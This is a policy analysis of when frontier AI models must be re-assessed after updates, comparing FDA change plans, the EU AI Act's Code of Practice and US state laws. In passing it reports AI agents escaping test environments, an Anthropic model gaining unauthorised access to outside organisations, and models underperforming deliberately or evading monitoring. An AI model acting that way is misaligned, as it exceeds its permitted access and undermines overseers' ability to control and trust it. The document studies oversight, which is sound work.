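Anthropic carries over analysis as well as findings when it groups similar models in a Risk Report, which avoids repeating the same argument for nearly identical models. But its Responsible Scaling Policy requires only "appropriate justification" and has no test of similarity. A good justification would show that the models are alike in each dangerous field, in their tendencies and in their safeguards, not just in their overall scores.

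### Small changes that add up

Suppose a developer requires a full audit after a fourfold gain in effective compute, and each update multiplies effective compute by 1.2. The total gain after each update is 1.2, 1.44, 1.73, 2.07, 2.49, 2.99, 3.58 and then 4.3 times, so the eighth update should lead to a full audit. A developer that compared each version only with the previous one would miss this, because each update alone is far below the fourfold threshold.

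Google's four autumn releases came about 16 days apart. At that pace, even small updates would soon exceed the limit:

| Gain per update | Updates needed to exceed 4 times | Time at one update every 16 days |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.1 times | 15 | 8 months |
| 1.2 times | 8 | 4 months |
| 1.5 times | 4 | 2 months |

Comparing every version with the reference model solves this problem and gives a more accurate total. If each comparison has a typical error of about 10%, and the errors are independent, multiplying eight estimated gains gives a typical error of about a third. Comparing the eighth version directly with the reference model keeps the typical error at about 10%.

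Safeguards can deteriorate in the same gradual way. If a developer accepts any update that adds no more than half a percentage point to the share of harmful requests the model answers, that share could rise from 1% to 5% in eight updates. The limit therefore has to apply to the total change since the full audit.

*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on self-improving robots, notes that limiting the risk from each round of updates does not guarantee safety over a system's lifetime. For example, if a test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe updates, the chance that it passes at least one of eight unsafe updates is 34%. To keep that chance at 5%, the test could wrongly pass only about 0.6% of unsafe updates. Developers also need new test questions from time to time, because if they use a test's results to choose between updates, later versions will tend to do well on that test whether or not they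 are safer.

Under Anthropic's rule, a new public model requires a separate analysis between Risk Reports only if it is significantly more capable than the models Anthropic has already analysed in public. An analysis in a system card counts, so each new system card can raise the level that the next model has to exceed. A series of small gains might therefore never require a separate analysis, though the next regular Risk Report would still cover the latest public model.

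To make these comparisons, the developer has to keep the reference model and the auditors' tools and software in working order. Once the old tests are saturated, testers can run harder ones on both the reference model and the new version.

### Choosing re-audit triggers

Developers can base re-audit triggers on six kinds of change. Each has typical errors.

| Trigger | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
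|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A large run that mainly teaches the model more languages | Reinforcement learning in one field, distillation or new tools |
| Elapsed time | A deadline that arrives when nothing has changed | A large gain soon after an audit |
| Test scores | Random variation, or test questions that leaked into the training data | A gain in an untested field, a saturated test or deliberate underperformance |
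| Deployment conditions | A new feature that is no help to an attacker | Tools that customers connect without telling the developer |
| Incidents | A widely reported failure that had little to do with the model | Harm that nobody detects or reports |
| Better elicitation methods | A technique that works on other models but not on this one | A technique that attackers keep secret |

A fixed interval is the easiest trigger for outsiders to check, but it can delay a needed audit. With a six-month interval, such as the one Anthropic used until February 2026, a change at a random point goes untested for three months on average. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally agreed that new evidence should prompt updates and that a fixed schedule alone would not be enough. The evidence could be a much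 more capable model, a new kind of attack, a new evaluation result or the failure of a core assumption. A schedule can also adapt to the pace of change. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows for more frequent evaluations if progress becomes too fast for its safety buffer.

Test scores relate more directly to the danger, but a sensitive trigger for a new audit will often go off by chance. Suppose a model gets about half of 1,000 questions right and the trigger is a rise of 3 points. An unchanged model would set it off in about 9% of comparisons. With ten such tests, at least one would trigger an audit about 61% of the time. The test may also be out of date. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends stating in advance the reasons to reconsider an evaluation, including saturation and contamination (the leaking of test questions into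 training data).

A new elicitation method can undermine the original audit even when the latest update was small. Suppose Model M succeeds at 20% of the cyber tasks, a later version succeeds at 22%, and 50% would indicate danger. If someone then finds a method that triples both scores, they rise to 60% and 66%. The later version is still only 1.1 times as successful as Model M, but both are now over the 50% threshold. The developer would need to audit Model M again, along with every version whose safety argument depended on the original audit.

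Incidents can reveal dangers that no tester thought of. In August, OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. But by the time an incident occurs, someone may already have been harmed. Including near misses would give some earlier warning, if staff report them.

These triggers work best together, with most alarms leading first to a light check. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework allows "lighter-touch" evaluations when the company releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. If a developer has ten alarms a year and two are real, a 20-day full audit for every alarm would take 200 working days. A three-day check for every alarm, followed by full audits for the two real ones, would take 70. This saving depends on the light checks identifying both real cases.

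Some changes should lead to a full audit without a light check first. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example, because the developer cannot recall them if a light check missed something. The check also has to address whatever prompted it, so a quick capability test would be of little use after a model evaded its monitoring.

### Change plans that a regulator approves in advance

A company that knows how it will update a product can ask a regulator to approve the updates in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows this for medical devices, under a law from December 2022. Under its current guidance for devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), a manufacturer can include a plan for future changes in its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make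 those changes without applying again each time.

An FDA webinar in January 2025 explained the three parts of a plan:

- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the AI, test the result and release the update, including the standards that the new version has to meet.
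- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change on its own, the effect of one change on another, and the cumulative effect of them all.

The webinar gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The plan allows the manufacturer to make detection faster as long as accuracy does not fall below a set level. If retraining makes image processing 20% faster and tests show performance statistically equivalent to the original, the manufacturer can release the update and record the change. The manufacturer has to apply again to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan does not include that change and it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

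A planned change must also keep the device within its intended use. Most changes to the plan itself need a new application, so a manufacturer usually cannot loosen a limit without one.

The law also guards against accumulated change. Many manufacturers get permission to sell a device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Under the U.S. Code, they have to compare it with the version of the marketed device that the FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan. RAPS (2024), an association for regulatory professionals, reports that a modified version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application. Keeping one reference model until the next full audit follows the same principle.

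The EU's AI Act contains a similar idea for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants. As adopted in 2024, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the Act's requirements) after any "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn after release, changes to the system or its performance do not count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

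Under Recital 128, a new assessment is due when a change may affect the system's compliance, such as a new software architecture, or when the system's intended purpose changes. There is little experience with this rule so far. In July 2026, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. General-purpose models come under different rules, including a separate test for models similar to one already judged safe.

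### Change plans for general-purpose models

The imaging system has one job, and its accuracy measures most of what could go wrong. Model M has thousands of uses, and some of the most important dangers come from uses that its developer never intended. No single accuracy limit could cover them. A change plan could still work for routine maintenance. An invented plan for Model M might let the developer compress the model, fix errors, and fine-tune it for tone or new languages, as long as:

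- tests show with 95% confidence that its success rate on the cyber tasks, 20% in January, remains below 25%, with similar limits for biology and AI research;
- it answers less than 1.5% of harmful requests in a standard set of attacks;
- its tools, users and usage limits stay the same;
- testers compare every version with the January model;
- the plan lapses after six months, or sooner if a new elicitation method substantially raises the January model's own scores.

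Changes A, B and D would fall outside this plan. Change A produces a new model, Change B raises cyber success to 60%, and Change D adds tools and opens fine-tuning to customers. Change C is harder to deal with because another company makes it. If that company trains on the developer's servers, the developer can run the tests automatically before allowing anyone to use the new version. If the company has its own copy of the weights, the developer may have no practical way to enforce the plan.

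The company also needs to know when the developer changes the underlying model. Lee and colleagues point out that AI applications often depend on models that another firm can update without notice. An FDA plan assumes that the manufacturer controls which version is in use. A company that builds on someone else's model would need a contract that keeps the audited version available, or at least enough warning to test the replacement.

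The plan should restrict how the model is trained as well as its test scores, for instance by ruling out data on hacking or biology, because fine-tuned models with identical results on one misalignment test can differ widely in other behaviour. Even then, a change that nobody thought to test for could go unnoticed.

Reinforcement learning is the hardest kind of update to include in a plan. The FDA expects a manufacturer to describe each change specifically enough to test it, but an AI developer often runs reinforcement learning without knowing exactly which abilities will result. The developer would need to forecast the run's effects in every dangerous field, and forecasts have so far been least reliable in areas such as hacking.

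## European Union rules on new and modified models

European Union law now requires developers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce the risks of those models before release and after later changes. The rules are fairly strict about a developer's own updates and much looser about changes that other companies make.

### Which models carry systemic-risk duties

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties on general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk", a risk of widespread harm that is specific to the most advanced models. The harm could be to public health, safety or fundamental rights, for example. The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model (or has one developed) and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based.

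The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, the EU's executive, applies these rules. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Model M, at 3×10^26, used 30 times that amount. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but may not argue that its safeguards remove the risk. The Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise over time, so a new model that only matches last year's leading models could avoid being classified as having systemic risk.

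The compute total includes fine-tuning and the generation of private training data, even data the developer later discards. It excludes evaluations and the training of a teacher model for distillation. The duties might therefore not apply to a distilled model, unless the Commission designated it or treated it as a version of its teacher.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will. Because companies plan their compute in advance, the guidelines expect an estimate before pre-training starts. The European Commission lists four further duties for these providers:

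- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

### Lighter-touch and full assessments

The Act does not specify how deep an evaluation should be. That detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drawn up by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues and published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance another way, and can expect more requests for information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

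Measure 1.2 of the Code provides for two depths of assessment. Throughout a model's life, the developer runs lighter-touch evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that it can define by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances (what the model's set-up allows it to do). If the results look worrying, the developer examines the model more broadly or deeply, or carries out the full process. Monitoring after release and reports of serious incidents can also lead to this further assessment.

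The full process has four steps. The developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. It must do this before the model first goes on the market and again whenever certain later changes occur. It need not repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

Appendix 3 sets the standard for evaluations in the full process, from which lighter-touch evaluations are exempt. Testers must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and must give the model the tools it is likely to have in use. They must also attack the safeguards, for instance by fine-tuning the model, to the extent that the case for release depends on those safeguards.

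The Code has no equivalent of the twofold, fourfold or sixfold intervals that developers once used. Under Measure 1.1, each developer must describe and justify its trigger points in a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. Developers can therefore adopt better measures of capability as they appear, but two companies could choose very different triggers and both comply, unless the AI Office objects.

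### Similarly safe or safer models

Appendix 2 of the Code allows a developer to do less if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The reference model must meet three conditions:

- it has been through the full process with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report, or it was on the market before the Code came out;
- the developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards;
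- there is no other reasonable ground to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions. First, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm than the reference model. Second, its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. Third, the developer must know of no difference in design, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. The developer may disregard minor capability gains that do not materially increase the risk, but must leave a safety margin for uncertainty.

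These tests apply to one systemic risk at a time, so a version could be similarly safe for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

The word "all" makes the benchmark test stricter than it looks. If two equally capable models take ten benchmarks and chance alone decides which scores higher on each, the new model has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of never scoring higher. In practice the result depends on the margin of error, which the Code does not quantify.

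A model that qualifies needs no independent external evaluators for that risk. The developer also does not have to give outside researchers free access to it after release or publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can skip the six-monthly update as well. The developer must still assess the model before release and justify the comparison to the AI Office. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

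It is unclear whether a version that skipped external evaluation in this way can later serve as a reference model. If it can, a developer could raise the baseline through a series of minor gains. The AI Office could prevent this by accepting only reference models that outsiders have tested. A more obvious weakness is that models from before July 2025 can serve as reference models without having gone through the full process, though most are no longer capable enough to be useful for comparison with a frontier model.

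### When outsiders have to test the model

For every other model, Appendix 3.5 requires qualified independent external evaluators as well as internal ones. The external evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. This definition is demanding because evaluators sometimes rely on developers for money.

The developer can proceed without external evaluators if it searched early and found none suitable. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The Commission has promised to take into account that the market for external evaluation is still developing, so developers may use this exception often.

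After a model's release, Measure 3.5 requires the developer to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer ordinarily cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

### Keeping the Model Report up to date

Before release, the developer writes a Model Report for the AI Office explaining why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that conclusion would no longer hold. Along with test results, the report describes how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ.

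Measure 7.6 requires an update, based on a new full process, if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The examples cover most of the re-audit triggers discussed earlier:

- one of the conditions named in the report has occurred;
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more inference compute;
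- people are using the model, or building it into systems, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- better evaluation methods, or other developments, suggest that the assessment was materially wrong.

If the developer deliberately changes the model, it has to complete the full process and the update before releasing the change. If the update is needed for another reason, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete it.

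| Event | Time limit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute will pass 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission within two weeks | AI Act, Article 52(1) |
| First safety framework | Confirm it within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release | Measure 1.1 |
| Review of the framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it | Measure 1.3 |
| Deliberate change that requires an updated report | Finish the assessment and update before releasing the change | Measure 7.6 |
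| One of the developer's most capable models stays on the market | Updated report at least every six months | Measure 7.6 |
| Developer confirms an updated report | AI Office gets access within five business days | Measure 7.7 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | Initial report within five days of learning of the model's involvement | Measure 9.3 |

The six-month rule has an exception for similarly safe models. It also does not apply if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report, or if the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.

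Measure 7.7 also lets a developer acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days (three weeks) late, as long as it provides an interim report without delay. At the pace of Google's autumn releases, a developer could release its next model before the AI Office received the full report on the previous one.

### The developer's own changes

The European Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning before or after release. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers distil, compress and merge models in an interlinked process, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

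A developer does not have to send a new notification for each update, but it must keep the documentation current and assess the model's risks continuously. The guidelines suggest combining ongoing checks with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. No amount of additional training is small enough to be exempt automatically. An exemption depends on whether the change is material, even if the developer calls the release a minor version.

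In the Code's glossary, "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use, so a developer cannot satisfy the Code by assessing only the safest version. But when the Code compares one model with another, it means a single version of each.

The drawback is that a series of updates never automatically counts as a new model, however much they add in total. The developer decides whether each change is material, and the six-month report is the main safeguard if it decides wrongly. The time limit works much like Anthropic's old six-month trigger, but without the compute trigger that accompanied it.

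### When another company becomes a provider

A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than one-third of the compute used to train the original.

If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, a fixed amount applies instead. This is one-third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3×10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and one-third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

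A company that modifies a systemic-risk model beyond the limit takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification. Its documentation has to cover only the modification.

The Commission justifies the rule partly by pointing to EU product law, which already treats a product as new only after important changes. It also does not want every company that fine-tunes a model to carry a provider's duties. It expects a model to change significantly after this much training, in ways the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen. The limit is a fraction instead of a fixed amount because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat equivalent modifications differently.

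The one-third limit is harder to defend than having a limit at all. The guidelines base it on an expectation rather than a measurement, and it is more than twice the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it describes as primarily forward-looking.

For very large models, the limit is also high in absolute terms. One-third of Model M's training compute is 10^26 FLOP, so another company could train M further with several times the Act's compute threshold for an entire systemic-risk model and still not become a provider. Successive modifications can together exceed even this limit. If three companies in turn each add 30% to the version they receive, and each measures its addition only against that version, the total compute more than doubles without any of them passing one-third.

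The fallback for unknown figures makes a modifier's duties depend on how open another company has been, even though that openness doesn't change how dangerous the modified model is. A modifier can use up to 10^26 FLOP if M's developer publishes its training compute, but only 3.3×10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth as much, if the developer keeps the figure secret and nobody can estimate it.

The most important objection is that compute is a poor measure of changes in behaviour, since a few thousand training examples can be enough to misalign a model or remove its refusals. The one-third limit may be reasonable for deciding who has to keep a provider's records, but it is a poor way to decide which modified models need testing. The guidelines leave some room to correct this, because the criterion is only indicative and the underlying question is whether the risk has changed significantly. The Commission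 could treat training aimed at hacking or at removing safeguards as significant however little compute it uses. It has said it will review the guidelines as technology and experience with enforcement develop.

### How OpenAI applies the Code

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, partly as the public summary of the safety framework that the Code requires. It follows the Code's structure closely, but its wording is looser in several places.

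| Subject | Code of Practice | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter-touch evaluations | The developer runs them at trigger points it has described and justified | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them, for example when it releases an updated model |
| Six-month update | Due unless an exception applies, such as no change in capabilities, tendencies or affordances | OpenAI decides every six months whether to update, and sees no need if capabilities have not "materially" changed |
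| External evaluation | Required unless the model is similarly safe or no qualified evaluator is available | OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators |

The difference in the six-month rule could matter for a change like D, because new tools alter a model's affordances and the Code's exception for an unchanged model would not apply. OpenAI's version of that exception mentions only capabilities. However, its framework also provides for an update if new uses or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk, which would cover some of these cases.

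The public document is a summary, so the version the AI Office sees may be firmer. OpenAI's practice may also be firmer, and its Preparedness Framework sometimes goes beyond what the law requires. But outsiders cannot hold a company to trigger points it has not published, and wording such as "may" gives them little basis for a complaint.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require safeguards, have a model recalled, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit of that size cannot closely examine every update, so oversight depends heavily on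 the companies' own reports.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The office asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about their extra duties. It also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

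On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman called the Act "fully enforced" and raised the possibility of restricting, withdrawing or recalling models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October, the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and model monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The disclosures concerned the attack on Hugging Face and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

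Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that it is uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, but the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with pre-training. If a court applied the exclusion to models in training, the duty to assess them at that stage would be much weaker, and developers would have less reason to test at checkpoints.

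According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December, and formal investigations could open before the end of the month. These cases concern escaped agents, so they may not settle how large an update must be before a developer has to reassess its model.

### Changes A to D under the EU rules

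Suppose that Model M is on the EU market and that its developer has signed the Code.

| Change | Status | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| A: new pre-training run by M's developer | New model | Notification, then the full process, external evaluators and a Model Report before release |
| B: reinforcement learning by M's developer | Same model, with materially greater capability | Full process and updated Model Report before release, with external evaluators for cyber risk |
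| C: another company's fine-tuning on legal documents | Modified model, but the company does not become a provider | No systemic-risk assessment by that company |
| D: new tools and customer fine-tuning | Same model, with new affordances | Full process and updated Model Report before release, if the change materially undermines the earlier justification |

Change A would almost certainly exceed 10^25 FLOP. The developer would need algorithms at least 180 times as efficient as M's to reach six times M's effective compute with less.

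Change B shows the advantage of the lifecycle rule. It used only 5% of M's training compute, but its developer has to reassess the model because success on cyber tasks tripled. If another company had done the same training, that company would not normally become a provider, because 1.5×10^25 FLOP is well below one-third of M's compute. But if M's compute were secret and impossible to estimate, the company would have used more than four times the fallback limit.

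The Code also handles Change D better than a rule based on compute or test scores would, because it lists new tools as a possible reason for an update. The developer would have to test M with those tools and test whether its safeguards still work after customers fine-tune it.

At 3×10^23 FLOP, Change C is far below both limits. If the legal company trained M on the developer's servers, the developer might count as the modifier, because control of the weights is an important factor under the guidelines. The change would then be part of M's lifecycle, and the developer would have to consider whether it was material. If the company has its own copy of the weights, M's developer still has to monitor how people use the model, but neither company has a clear duty to test whether the legal version still refuses dangerous requests.

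## United States rules on new and modified models

No U.S. federal law requires developers to test an AI model before releasing it. California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish what they have done about the most serious risks, and to report again when they release a "substantially modified" model. None of the three laws defines that phrase. Illinois will also require an annual independent audit from 2028.

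### California's compute threshold

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models". The unofficial copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines these as models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. This is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Model M used three times the California threshold.

The compute total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. California's rule is therefore consistent with proposals to count compute used after pre-training. A developer that used 0.9×10^26 FLOP for pre-training and 0.2×10^26 for reinforcement learning would have a frontier model. But the definition does not mention compute used for a teacher model, so a distilled model could stay below the threshold unless a court treated distillation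 as a material modification.

Most companies that modify someone else's model have no duties under SB 53. The law defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. This most naturally means that another company's compute does not count, so an outside company would become a frontier developer only if it trained Model M further with more than 10^26 FLOP of its own. For Model M, the EU's one-third rule happens to give the same amount.

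### Reports on new and modified models

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report gives basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise:

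- its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results;
- how far outside evaluators were involved;
- what else it did to follow its own safety framework.

A system card that contains this information is enough. A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

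Making a model available to a third party counts as deploying it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A developer can therefore give a model to outside testers, or use it internally for months, without publishing a report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

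SB 53 leaves large developers to define "substantially modified". Each must publish a framework that describes how it determines when a model has changed enough to need a new report. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. The EU's Code also lets developers choose trigger points, but they must justify their choices to the AI Office.

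A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so it has a reason to keep the framework vague. A developer whose framework sets the trigger at a fourfold rise in effective compute has to report at that point, while one whose framework refers only to "significant" changes can defend almost any decision. Smaller frontier developers also have to report substantial modifications, but they need not publish a framework, so outsiders may never learn what test they apply.

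California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. Those would also be good tests for a definition of "substantially modified", but that phrase is not among the terms the department must review.

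### New York's version

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment that largely rewrote it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text, as printed for the New York State Senate (2026), has the same compute threshold as California's law, counts later training in the same way, and requires the same reports. It also lets developers define "substantially modified" in their own frameworks.

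The main difference for re-audits is that New York creates an office in its Department of Financial Services that may adopt regulations to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements. The office could probably use this power to define which changes to a model are substantial, for example by listing the addition of new tools or a set rise in capability in a dangerous field. That would be the easiest way to improve the state rules, because it would not need a new law.

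Earlier drafts of the RAISE Act required a third-party audit, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

### The fixed limits in SB 1047

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, set numerical thresholds for modified models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It would initially have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train, as well as fine-tuned versions of those models if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. A fine-tuned version below those limits would have counted as a derivative, and the original developer's duties would have extended to it.

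These limits would have been much easier to check than a standard based on the word "substantially". For Model M, 3×10^25 FLOP is a tenth of the original training compute, so the bill was also stricter than the EU's one-third rule. But Change B, which tripled Model M's success on cyber tasks, used only half the bill's compute limit. The cost condition would also have weakened over time, because $10 million buys more training as computing gets cheaper.

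SB 53 dropped several of SB 1047's requirements, including safety procedures before training, the ability to shut a model down fully, and annual third-party audits, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*.

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo audits under SB 315, which its governor signed in early July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a first, with no counterpart in California or New York. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

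Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks compliance with the section of the law on safety frameworks and reports. This covers whether the developer:

- has a framework that addresses every required subject, and follows it;
- published the required reports on new and substantially modified models;
- sent the state its summaries of risks from internal use;
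- avoided materially false or misleading statements about risk and compliance.

The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The report must also describe the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed.

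The Illinois act does not require the auditor to test a model, so in Brundage and colleagues' terms the audit is mainly verification, with little or no evaluation. An auditor could find that a developer had followed a weak framework perfectly. But the audit could also reveal that a developer had ignored its own re-audit trigger, which outsiders would otherwise have trouble discovering.

The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

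The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have relevant competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety, and must disclose conflicts of interest among its staff. These are reasonable minimum conditions, but an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. The act also does not require a waiting period before people move between auditor and developer, although Brundage and colleagues recommend one at their second assurance level.

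A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The maximum first penalty is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to need an audit, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that a second-level audit would cost about the same amount, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent.

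| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 FLOP, including later training | Same | Same |
| Who decides what "substantially modified" means | The developer | The developer, unless the new office makes a rule | The developer |
| Independent audit | None | None | Annual, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
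| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### An audit that follows the calendar

Illinois requires an audit every year, and a capability gain of any size doesn't make the next one due sooner. A developer could release a far more capable model the day after an audit and wait a year for the next, yet it would have to pay for an annual audit even if it had changed nothing. At the pace of Google's autumn releases, a developer could release more than 20 new models between audits. If effective compute grew 12-fold a year, as it did from 2018 to 2024, it would go through nearly two of Anthropic's old fourfold steps in that time.

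Outsiders can easily check whether a company has met a fixed audit date. A company's controls also tend to change more slowly than its models, so checking the controls once a year may be enough. But an annual audit does not replace testing new models. Auditors embedded at a developer can examine a change as it happens, while an annual auditor may learn of it months after release.

The state laws require developers to report critical safety incidents, but none explicitly requires a new assessment of the model involved. New York and Illinois do require a large developer to renew a separate filing about its ownership and contacts whenever ownership of a frontier model is transferred. The legal consequences of a sale are therefore clearer than those of a large capability gain, such as a tripled score on hacking tasks.

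### How the federal government chooses models to test

Federal testing before release is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to "major new models" before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer. The word "major" is as open to judgement as "substantially". Google and Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

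In June, President Donald Trump signed an order that selects models by what they can do. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber ability and a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The process works as follows:

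1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access.

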